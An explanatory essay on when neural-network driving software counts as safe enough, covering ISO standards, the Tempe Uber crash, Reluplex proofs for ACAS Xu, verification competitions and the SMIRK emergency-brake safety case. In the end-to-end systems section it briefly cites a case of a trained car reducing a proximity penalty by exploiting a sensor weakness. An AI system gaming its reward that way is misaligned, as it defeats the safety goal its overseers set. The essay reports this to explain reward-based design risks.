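# When a neural-network driving system counts as ready: performance thresholds and programmed correctness

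## Two ways to judge driving software

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged, with no person watching the road. A supervised system also steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch and take over when needed. Both kinds now depend on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of internal numbers to examples. For decades, car makers have judged the software that controls brakes and airbags by checking it against a written description of what it must do. Nobody has written a complete description of driving in city traffic, so a company that wants to put a network on the road must decide on other grounds that it drives well enough. Regulators, courts and the public then accept or contest that decision.

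A car can need both *programmed correctness* and a *performance threshold*. Software has programmed correctness when it meets its *specification*, a checkable statement of what a system must do in every situation the specification covers. Engineers show this by proof, review and testing. A performance threshold is a level of measured performance, such as a crash rate, that a system must reach before anyone accepts it.

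### A braking rule and a pedestrian detector

A car might have two functions. One is a hand-written rule that triggers full braking when the gap to an obstacle falls below a computed distance. The other is a neural network that takes a camera image and outputs whether a pedestrian is ahead.

For a stationary obstacle, a simple version of the rule computes the distance as

d = v·t + v² / (2a)

where v is the car's speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s², d comes to 10 + 25 = 35 metres. The requirement fits in a sentence: whenever the measured gap is smaller than d, the software must command full braking.

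A reviewer can compare that sentence with the code and look for mistakes, such as a speed in km/h where the formula needs metres per second. A tester can enter a gap of 34.9 metres, then 35.1, and check that only the smaller one triggers the brakes. Testers also measure how much of the program their tests run. One measure is branch coverage, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines in *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) as the percentage of a program's branches that run during a test. An if-statement has two branches, so covering both requires a case where the car brakes and a case where it doesn't. Because the rule is a few lines of arithmetic, an engineer can also prove that, for every speed and gap in the permitted range, the program issues the brake command exactly when required.

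All of this is *verification*, which means checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that a system that meets its specification is safe and suitable in actual use. The braking rule can be coded correctly and still fail validation. On a slippery road where the tyres manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 60 metres to stop, but it still starts braking only 35 metres from the obstacle and hits it at about 51 km/h.

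A pedestrian detector is harder to specify. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, asked what the specification for recognizing a pedestrian would be. An engineer can write "identify pedestrians" as a top-level requirement and trace it to the harm it prevents, but somebody then has to state which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. Salay and colleagues cited evidence that rules capture human categories like this only in part, and that examples have to supply the rest. Partial rules can still be useful. If no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, for example, engineers can use that fact to reject some false detections, though it won't help them detect a child behind a parked van.

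So engineers train the detector instead of writing it. A network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its constants, the *weights*, start at arbitrary values. People label many images as containing a pedestrian or not. A training program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label, measures the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. The program repeats this many times, and then the engineers freeze the weights. A *release* is one fixed version of the driving software, with its weights frozen.

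Engineers judge a trained network by running it on labelled images kept out of training and counting its errors. If 10,000 of those images contain a pedestrian and the network misses 20, its miss rate is 0.2%. The engineers can lower that rate by accepting weaker signals as pedestrians, but this causes more false alarms, which can make the car brake hard on a motorway. The images don't determine whether 0.2% is good enough, so somebody has to choose an acceptable rate.

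An estimated error rate is also less reliable than it looks. Salay and colleagues noted that it carries only a statistical guarantee and that the rate on the road may differ. The images used to estimate it may not represent what the car will meet, and dangerous situations are the most likely to be missing because they are rare.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* rejected the idea that the labelled images could serve as the specification, and *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) repeats the objection. A set of examples leaves out most of what can happen. Training does not verify the network either, because it pushes the network to agree with those same examples, which makes agreement close to guaranteed.

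The usual methods of checking software are also less effective for neural networks. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of checking methods for machine learning in cars, concluded that some process requirements in the main automotive standard, such as code inspection and coverage measurement, cannot apply to learned software. The detector's code, for example, is mostly a loop of arithmetic that is much the same whether the network is excellent or useless. A single image may run nearly every branch, so a perfect coverage score would be almost no evidence that the network works well.

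Some of the standard's techniques still apply to neural networks. Of the 75 software techniques in the relevant part of that standard, 34 apply to individual software units, and Salay and colleagues assessed each of those 34. Testing at boundary values carries over unchanged. Fault injection also works, by breaking links in the network. A step-by-step walk-through of the code needs adapting, and a ban on reusing variable names has no meaning for a network. Researchers have also proved properties of some networks, including one for aircraft collision avoidance, but a proof needs a property that can be stated in numbers, and nobody can yet state "there is a person in this picture" that way.

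### Three mistakes about the contrast

Although people often describe neural networks as random, a frozen network is deterministic, so the same image produces the same output every time. (Some chips add numbers in a varying order, which can change the last digits, but this variation comes from the computer and engineers can remove it.) Training does involve chance. As Salay and colleagues observed, training twice on the same data may produce two different networks, which makes it hard to reuse an old safety assessment for a new release. Determinism also doesn't show that the detector's answers are right, and engineers have no statement of the right answer for every image.

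Verified software can still be unsafe, because verification only shows that software meets its specification, and people can write bad specifications. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an American recall of a driving automation system whose maker had intentionally programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, in violation of traffic law.

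Designers also leave situations out. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle running a developmental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, described the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." The car's radar first detected Herzberg about 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, changed the classification several times, and never predicted that her path would cross the car's lane. Better recognition might have helped, but the design also had to account for people who cross outside crosswalks.

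Conventional engineering used numerical thresholds before machine learning did, and car makers have long accepted failure rates for hardware. Texas Instruments (2020), a chip maker, tabulates the limits that ISO sets for random hardware failures, which vary with how dangerous a failure would be. The strictest class allows at most 10 FIT, and the two classes below it at most 100. FIT stands for "failures in time", and one FIT is one failure per billion hours, according to the engineering magazine In Compliance. The strictest class therefore allows one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation, and does not require proof that a part will never fail.

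The same limits exclude systematic faults, which are faults in the design itself, including software bugs. Texas Instruments gives the example of a car designed with square wheels. It makes no sense to ask how many times per billion hours the wheels are square. The remedy is a rigorous development process that catches the mistake.

A network's errors fit neither category well. They repeat, as design faults do, because a detector that misreads an image once will misread the same image again. But engineers mostly cannot find these errors by reading the design, so they measure how often they occur, as they do with chip failures. These measurements have a weaker basis than those for chips, because chip designers can draw on published models of how components fail, while a detector's failure rate depends on who happens to be standing in the road.

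### Separate parts or one network

How much this matters for a whole car depends on how its makers arrange the software. In a *modular system*, they divide the work among separate parts, and Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the usual sequence in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*. Sensors collect data, and a localization part locates the car. A perception part finds and classifies nearby objects, a prediction part forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planning part chooses a path, and a control part turns the path into steering and braking. Some parts are networks and others are hand-written.

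The braking rule fits such a system well because the gap to the obstacle is a number passed from one part to another. Engineers can record it, compare it with the true distance and test the rule separately. But the proof covers only how the rule responds to the gap it receives. If perception outputs 60 metres when the true distance is 30, the rule will not brake, even though it is working as verified.

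An *end-to-end system* is one jointly trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path or directly to the controls. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In the first, the network learns to reproduce human drivers' steering and pedal use in recorded situations. After this stage it drives competently in ordinary situations but is weak in rare ones, which have few recordings. In the second, engineers let the network drive, much of the time in simulation, and adjust it using a numerical reward for outcomes such as wider safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions.

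A reward is a poor specification, even though engineers write it down. Salay and colleagues gave the example of a car that is penalized for getting too close to other vehicles. In training, the car might learn to reduce the penalty by exploiting a weakness in a sensor, so that the sensor doesn't detect how close the other vehicles are.

They also objected to end-to-end designs more generally. The main automotive standard relies on dividing software into components that people can understand and check separately. In an end-to-end network, any such division emerges from training and may change arbitrarily when engineers retrain on slightly different data. The network may have no internal value that represents the gap. In 2017 they recommended that ISO not encourage the approach, but the industry has since moved towards it. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that traffic is too varied for engineers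 to write a rule for each rare case, and that end-to-end networks trained on data from large fleets already outperform modular systems in some respects, including passenger comfort. They are probably right about hand-written rules. Their case for safety relies on early operating experience, which provides little evidence about crashes that happen once in millions of miles.

Some designs fall between the two. Salay and colleagues suggested limiting the learned part to a "safety envelope", a set of actions known to be safe. Engineers can then check the limits even though they can't check the learned part, provided the limits don't depend on faulty perception.

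### Harm with a fault and harm without one

Two international standards cover different parts of driving safety. One of them, ISO 26262, covers faults. It defines safety as the *absence of unreasonable risk*, so some risk may remain, but only as much as society would find acceptable in the context. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

A manufacturer that follows ISO 26262 begins by listing what could go wrong if the electronics malfunctioned. For the braking function, one entry would be full braking on a motorway for no reason. The engineers rate each event by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and by how well the driver or others could control it. These ratings determine the required level of rigour, from A to D, with D the strictest. The engineers then set a safety goal, derive detailed requirements from it, and write the software.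 The process depends on having these requirements, because the engineers check each layer of the work against the requirements above it.

The standard also covers only malfunctions. In an earlier edition, ISO stated that the standard does not address "the nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. That was tolerable when the function was to fire an airbag, but it leaves out the braking rule on the slippery road and a detector that misses a pedestrian against a low sun even though the camera, chip and code are all working properly.

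ISO published ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in 2022 to cover this second kind of harm. In the introduction, ISO explains that ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it. Systems that sense their surroundings can cause harm without such faults by misperceiving the scene, coping badly with changed conditions, or acting in ways people do not expect. ISO adds that these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning.

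The newer standard, ISO 21448, has a term for each half of the problem. An *insufficiency of specification* is a gap or error in what the designers asked for, such as a following distance that is too short. A *performance insufficiency* is a technical limit, such as the detector's weakness in glare. Either can cause harm when a triggering condition occurs, here the sun at a certain angle. Under the standard, a manufacturer looks for these conditions, then changes the function or restricts where it may operate. The manufacturer also tests known dangerous situations, searches for unknown ones, and keeps monitoring after the cars are on sale.

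The manufacturer must also set *acceptance criteria*, which are performance or process conditions that a system must meet before release. In the 2021 draft of the standard, ISO gave two examples. One was a rate of one accident per X kilometres, taken from traffic statistics, though the draft gave no value for X. The other compared an unwanted tug from a lane-keeping system with a sideways gust of wind, which drivers are known to handle. ISO 21448 thus makes performance thresholds a formal part of car engineering but leaves much of the argument about their level to the people who apply it.

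Koopman and Widen doubt that even this goes far enough, because situations that nobody listed keep arising on public roads. As they read the standard, it allows for engineers discovering dangerous situations by trial, but still depends on the engineers being able to complete the specification well enough before the cars go into service.

### What "safe enough" means

*Positive risk balance* is an alternative to absence of unreasonable risk. It requires that a system cause less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. A German government ethics commission, set up in 2016, made the idea prominent. It has obvious appeal because it favors using the system that kills fewer people.

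The two tests can give different results. Suppose human drivers on some network of roads kill 100 people a year, two of them construction workers. Automated cars replace the human drivers and kill 60 people a year, 15 of them construction workers, because the detector is bad at recognizing people in reflective clothing. The cars clearly save lives overall. Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, used a similar case in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* and thought that courts and the public would probably not tolerate it. He argued that engineers have a duty to remove risks that a more rigorous process would avoid, whatever the overall death rate. He also objected that nobody can drive enough test miles before release to measure that rate directly.

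However, forty people in the example are alive who would otherwise have died, and a regulator who withdraws the cars until the makers fix the detector has to answer for the deaths the cars would have prevented. The argument for a positive balance is strongest when the defect is hard to fix, and weak when the maker knows about the defect and could repair it in a month.

Koopman and Widen add that the human baseline is hard to establish on comparable terms. They also observe that the American regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, looks for a defect behind a pattern of harm and can require a recall, but has not historically weighed a vehicle's net effect on safety. European rules combine the two tests. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), a United Nations regulation and a European Union regulation both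 treat safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving performance as the baseline for what is acceptable.

Whichever test a company adopts, it increasingly presents its evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. No evidence covers all driving, so the stated use normally specifies an *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the designers intend the system to drive. A safety case can combine a proof about the braking rule with test scores for the detector and records from the road. Koopman and Widen point out a weakness in UL 4600, an American standard built around safety cases. The people who write the case also decide what "safe" means in it, so a reader has to check the definition as well as the evidence.

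### Four meanings of "ready"

Much confusion in public argument about automated cars comes from the word "ready", which covers at least four separate decisions.

A car may be ready to test with a safety driver even if its software is still quite poor, as long as the company has grounds to believe that the driver can catch the software's mistakes in time. Uber's vehicle in Tempe was at this stage of testing.

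Being ready to drive with nobody watching is much harder. Under ISO 26262, engineers may give credit for a driver's ability to control a malfunction, and Koopman and Widen note that this credit is a problem once there is no driver. The system must also keep itself inside its operational design domain. For example, it must refuse a trip into heavy snow and cope acceptably if the snow starts partway through a trip. A human driver used to handle both malfunctions and these conditions. A good record under supervision does not transfer directly to driverless use, because it reflects the performance of the software and the supervisor together. The supervisor prevented some crashes by taking the wheel.

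Where the law provides for legal approval, a public authority decides whether to grant it, and the approval covers an applicant as well as a machine. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the intergovernmental International Transport Forum (ITF), uses the British legal term "Authorised Self-Driving Entity" for the applicant, which is the car maker, software company or joint venture of the two that puts a vehicle forward for authorisation as self-driving. Approval shows that the applicant has satisfied the authority's rules, so how much it shows about safety depends on what those rules require.

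Finally, a company may be ready to accept liability for crashes in place of the person in the driving seat. This is a commercial and legal commitment, and a company can hold back from it long after its cars drive well. In the supervised systems that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, the car may steer, brake and choose lanes for the whole trip without help, but the driver remains responsible throughout.

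## An aircraft collision-avoidance network with proved properties

Engineers have proved facts about a few neural networks with almost as much rigour as the braking rule allows. The best-known are 45 small networks that researchers developed for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives turning advice when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that, across whole ranges of encounters, most of these networks never give certain kinds of bad advice.

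### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu set up the encounter as a mathematical decision problem, with the aim of avoiding collisions without too many disruptive alerts. Instead of writing the advice by hand, they had a computer calculate a score for each possible piece of advice in each situation. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that the resulting table covers 120 million situations with five scores each, and takes over 2 gigabytes even after engineers thinned the original by a factor of 180. They wanted something under about 120 megabytes, so that it would run on older aircraft computers without anyone having to certify new ones.

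Seven quantities identify a situation:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's own heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the drone's
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the drone and the intruder
- τ, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation
- the previous advice

The five possible outputs are "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one 3 degrees per second.

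Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores, with extra penalties for errors that would change which advice scored best. One large network fitted into 2.4 megabytes, and its best advice differed from the table's in 2% of situations, but it took 50 times as long to run as a table lookup. They then trained a separate small network for each combination of τ (nine values) and previous advice (five values), making 45 networks with five inputs and five outputs each. The versions that Katz and colleagues checked each have 300 hidden units in six layers.

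In 10 million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions occurred in 1.45 of every 10,000 with the final set of small networks, compared with 1.47 with the table. The networks' advice reversed direction slightly more often than the table's. The networks were a prototype. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as a set of large tables and proposes another way to shrink them.

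Simulation could not show whether the networks were safe to use. A table has a finite number of entries, but a network also gives advice for every point between them, so it could give bad advice at a point that no simulated encounter tested.

### A property written as inequalities

One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked concerns a head-on encounter. If the intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not output "clear of conflict". In feet, radians and feet per second, the encounter is:

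1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800

−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06

ψ ≥ 3.10

v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a ψ of 3.14 would mean that the aircraft are flying in exactly opposite directions. In these networks the advice with the lowest score wins, so the requirement on the outputs is that at least one turn scores lower than "clear of conflict":

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right)

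The researchers required this of 42 networks. They left out three that apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will keep their vertical separation for another minute or more.

To prove the property, a program called a solver searches for a violation, meaning an input inside those ranges for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the turns. If the solver finds one, engineers can examine that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in the ranges.

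### Splitting each unit into two cases

Each hidden unit adds up the values from the layer before, multiplied by its weights, and adds a constant. If the sum s is positive the unit outputs s, and if it is negative the unit outputs zero. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(s) = max(0, s)

This is the only nonlinear step in the network, and it has two linear pieces: the output is s when s ≥ 0 (the active case) and 0 when s ≤ 0 (the inactive case). Once the solver has fixed a case for every unit, the network becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, can then determine whether any input satisfies all of them.

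Katz and colleagues use a running example small enough to solve on paper. It has one input x, two hidden units a and b, and one output y:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, −x)

y = a + b

To check that y never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1, the solver looks for an x in that range with y > 1. Two units with two cases each give four combinations to try.

| Unit a | Unit b | Possible x | Output y | Can y exceed 1? |
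|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x | no |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x | no |
| active | active | only 0 | 0 | no |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 | no |

No combination gives a violation, so the requirement holds for every x in the range, including values that nobody tried. If the requirement had been that y never exceeds 0.8, the first row would have given a counterexample at x = 0.9.

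Each additional unit doubles the number of combinations, so 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is far too many to try. A cleverer method might avoid most of this work on a particular network, but probably not on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, and nobody has found an algorithm for any NP-complete problem that stays fast in the worst case.

Their solver, Reluplex, reduces the number of splits by narrowing the range of values each unit can take. If x in the small example runs only from 0.2 to 1, then a must be active and b inactive, so neither needs splitting. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

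Reluplex also delays splitting as long as it can. Suppose it has to determine whether y can reach 0.5 when x is between 0 and 1. The solver starts with every value at zero and raises y to 0.5. It then raises a to 0.5 to match y, and x to 0.5 to match a. All the values are now consistent, so the solver has found that y can reach 0.5, and it didn't have to split either unit. In the experiments, Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times.

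### Proofs, counterexamples and running times

The table gives the results that Katz and colleagues reported, with the total running time for each property.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear" stays at or below 1500 | 45 | proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same encounter: "clear" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 |
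| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear" | 42 | proved for all | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly than the drone: never "clear" | 42 | proved for all | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer in time | n/a |
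| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 1 | counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Distant intruder: "clear" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real fault. The network's output differed from the lookup table's, and simulations had shown the same discrepancy. The researchers planned to retrain the network.

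The researchers concluded, however, that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so if that advice was to turn, they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. The fault was in the requirement, but people still had to decide whether to change the requirement or the networks.

Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. It checks that rounding errors stay small, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. The properties are also modest. At the speeds in property 3, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second would hardly help. The proof rules out an absurd output, but it does not show that a drone following the advice avoids collisions. To show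 that, engineers would also have to model how both aircraft move, which the researchers left for later work.

Solvers have since become much faster. Researchers compare them in an annual competition, which drew eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) and eleven in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that three tools answered all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu set, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per question. The set includes property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out.

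Some solvers have bugs. The organizers recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the tool that came fourth in the main track, and 955 from an unfinished newcomer. They eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that others can check.

### Why the method stops at the camera

Property 3 takes only a few lines to state because every input to the network is a physical quantity. "Straight ahead" is a range of θ, and "close" is a range of ρ. The researchers also had the lookup table as a reference for the right advice.

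For a pedestrian detector, the condition on the input is hard to write. Salay and colleagues pointed out that rules only partly describe which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. Even a small colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 numbers, and setting limits on each one doesn't help, because the same grey value at the same spot can belong to a coat or to the road. A formula that picked out exactly the images with pedestrians would itself be a perfect detector, so nobody would need to train a network.

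This obstacle remains. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, by Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, summarizes an April 2024 seminar of safety engineers and researchers. The participants called it an open challenge to link safety requirements, which people write in terms of meaning, to the pixels a network works on. They also thought formal methods were a poor fit for problems with very many inputs. On size alone, that now looks too pessimistic, because researchers can use the 2026 tools to answer many questions about image networks with millions of weights, though most of those questions are not about finding pedestrians.

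### What verifiers prove about images

Most of the questions concern *local robustness*. A network is locally robust at an input x, for a margin δ, if changing each number in x by at most δ never changes the network's answer. This definition does not need the missing formula because it starts from one image that a person has already labelled. The solver then considers every image that can be made by slightly lightening or darkening its pixels.

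Katz and colleagues had tried this on an ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points. At one point, the solver found a change of 0.05 that altered the advice and proved that no change of 0.025 could alter it. At another, the solver took four hours to prove that no change of 0.1 could alter the advice.

In the 2026 competition, one set of 200 questions used networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes. The best tool proved robustness for 127, found counterexamples for 33, and did not answer the other 40 within the 100 seconds allowed for each. The proposers had removed the easiest cases, so the figures understate how often a proof succeeds on an ordinary image.

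Networks that are easier to prove robust also tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include results for networks trained for provable robustness on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, but a solver could prove only 66.0% both correct and robust to changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.8%. A network of the same design trained for changes of 8/255, or about 3%, classified 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% could be proved both correct and robust to changes of that size. A detector that was wrong that often would be useless in a car, though the comparison is rough because a pedestrian detector has fewer classes to tell apart.

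Some of the competition's tasks are closer to driving. One covers three networks that recognize German traffic signs, with three test images per network and five margins. The most accurate of the three scored 96.5% on German signs, 88.2% on Belgian ones and 81.5% on Chinese ones, even though its makers kept only the sign types the countries share. Proofs about a few German photographs would not have revealed that drop. Another task uses a much reduced version of YOLOv2, an object detector, and counts a property as proved if the detector still reports the same object in at least one of its boxes after small changes to the image.

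Proving local robustness has some value for a car because it shows that sensor noise, or an attacker's slight alteration of the image, will not change the network's output. But a low sun, or a pedestrian taking one step to the left, changes many pixels by far more than 3%. The proof also covers only images close to one that has already been collected. If the network misses a pedestrian in that image, the proof shows only that it would still miss her after small changes.

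Researchers have tried to describe larger and more meaningful sets of images. One approach varies the camera's position instead of the pixels. The competition's version uses indoor scenes and moves the camera by about a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 20 metres per second covers in half a microsecond.

A more promising approach puts a second network, an image generator, in front of the one that engineers want to check. In one competition task, the generator takes five numbers, the distance to a vehicle ahead and four values that vary the surroundings, and draws the camera image. The network under test then estimates the distance from that image. The solver treats the two as a single network with five inputs, so engineers can again write a requirement in physical terms. Here the requirement is that for every distance within a small range, the estimate must stay within a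 slightly larger range. The best tools answered 20 of the 21 questions, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Of all the tasks, this one comes closest to property 3 for a camera. However, a proof covers only images that the generator can draw, and nobody has proved that these include what a real camera will record.

The aviation method applies more directly to driving networks with a few physical inputs. CORA, one of the 2026 tools, can check that a car controlled by a neural network keeps a safe distance over a period of time. The participants in the 2024 seminar also reported successful proofs about decision-making and path planning. They expected formal methods to be most useful for monitors and other safeguards around a learned component. The component itself would be treated as a black box that errs with some probability, which engineers have to estimate by testing.

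## A pass mark for one learned component: the SMIRK emergency brake

Engineers set a limit on the errors of a network that reads camera images and test whether it stays within that limit. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published every step of this work for one component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, because researchers had no open example to study. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a driving simulator. RISE, the Swedish research institute behind it, warns against ever using it in a real vehicle. The code, data and safety case are public, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. In two places, the results look worse than the safety case claims.

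### A radar, a camera and two networks

SMIRK assists a human driver and controls only the brakes. Its radar reports objects ahead, and hand-written code calculates the time left before a collision. When that time falls below 4 seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to a neural network, the detector, which draws a box around anything it identifies as a pedestrian and gives a confidence score. The detector is YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf design with about 7.5 million weights. The camera supplies ten images a second, each 752 by 480 pixels.

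A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. It compresses the picture into a much smaller set of numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. Because the researchers trained it only on their development images, it rebuilds similar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the copy differs too much from the original, the software treats the object as an anomaly and does not brake. Otherwise, a few hand-written rules check that the object is physically plausible, for example that a pedestrian is not in mid-air. If the object passes, the car brakes at full power.

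Borg and colleagues chose a very narrow operational design domain so that they could produce a complete safety case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a clearly marked single-lane country road, in clear daylight with the sun overhead and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, so a detector with a range of 80 metres has just enough range for a pedestrian who is standing still.

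### The six stages of the safety case

The safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages, each of which adds part of the argument and its supporting evidence. The paper distinguishes safety claims from performance claims, because a component can only be safe in a particular system, role and environment. For SMIRK, the stages required 34 documents, data sets and other items.

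*Scoping* starts from the requirement that the whole system must brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian. The team identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who may well die, although the driver can still brake. The second, which the team called ghost braking, is that SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

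In the *requirements* stage, the team derived two requirements for the learned component from these hazards. It must identify every pedestrian once the time to collision falls below 4 seconds, and it must reject objects unlike those in the training data. The team then added numerical limits and required the component to work for pedestrians of any size and appearance.

The *data* stage treats the data as an encoding of the component's specification, as Paterson and colleagues put it. Salay and colleagues had rejected that idea, and AMLAS partly addresses their objection by requiring engineers to write down what the data must contain and then check that it does. SMIRK's images had to cover, among other things, distances from 10 to 100 metres, all viewing angles and partly hidden pedestrians.

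The researchers generated these images with scripts. They took eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. The catalogue had no girls or female construction workers. Each figure crossed the road or walked along it in 616 scenarios that varied in speed, angle and distance, for 4,928 in total. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. AI Sweden's *SMIRK and MoreSMIRK datasets* include a later extension with 104 sequences of several pedestrians at once.

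In the *learning* stage, the developers trained the detector on three of the adults and the cylinder, and tested it on two other adults, the spheres and the cones. They set the confidence score above which a detection counts at 0.448, the value that gave one false positive per thousand images on part of the development data.

For *verification*, engineers who had not helped develop the networks tested them on 208,884 images the developers had never used. The images showed the three remaining figures (a woman in business clothes, the boy and the construction worker) along with cubes and pyramids.

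Finally, *deployment* covers tests of the complete system, a log of its known errors, and an argument that the car responds acceptably when a network fails. SMIRK responds to an anomaly by leaving the braking to the driver, which an automated driving system could not do.

### Where the limits came from and how SMIRK did

The table gives four of the numerical requirements and the verification results.

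| Requirement | Source of the limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect at least 93% within 80 m | an example in the AMLAS guidance | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss at most 7% within 50 m | earlier research on monitoring neural networks | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | the same research | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences within 80 m | an earlier study of pedestrian detection at crossings | 0.13% | 2.3% |

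The component also had to place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position, and its largest error was 12.8 cm. It had to process ten images a second, and the slowest image took 52 milliseconds. The detection rates in the first row are somewhat too low, because Borg and colleagues divided by all the images, including some with no pedestrian in view. Excluding those images raises the 94.4% to 98%.

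The limit on false positives is 70 times stricter than the limit on misses. This fits the hazard analysis, in which the driver can make up for a missed pedestrian but not for ghost braking. The 7% limit on misses therefore depends on an attentive driver.

The pedestrian detector alone failed the third requirement, partly because it classified pyramids as pedestrians. The anomaly detector solved that problem by rejecting every geometric shape in the tests. It also rejected real pedestrians, and the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972.

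Some false positives in these tests don't matter. The testers divided the area shared by the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two cover, and counted any result below 0.5 as a false positive. The team chose that cutoff after discussion. In one image, the detector boxed the visible part of a pedestrian, but the true box was much larger, so the detection scored 0.3 and counted as a false positive even though braking would have been correct.

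The fourth requirement is one of the two places where the results fall short. As written, it allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the results table in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* uses a limit of 3%. The measured rate was 2.3%, which is within the table's limit but above the written one.

The other problem is that adding the anomaly detector raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed the construction worker from 54 to 2,600. For the woman, the number rose only from 74 to 87. Borg and colleagues give separate results for men, women and children, and the worker is the only man in the verification images. He probably looked too different from the three adults in the training images.

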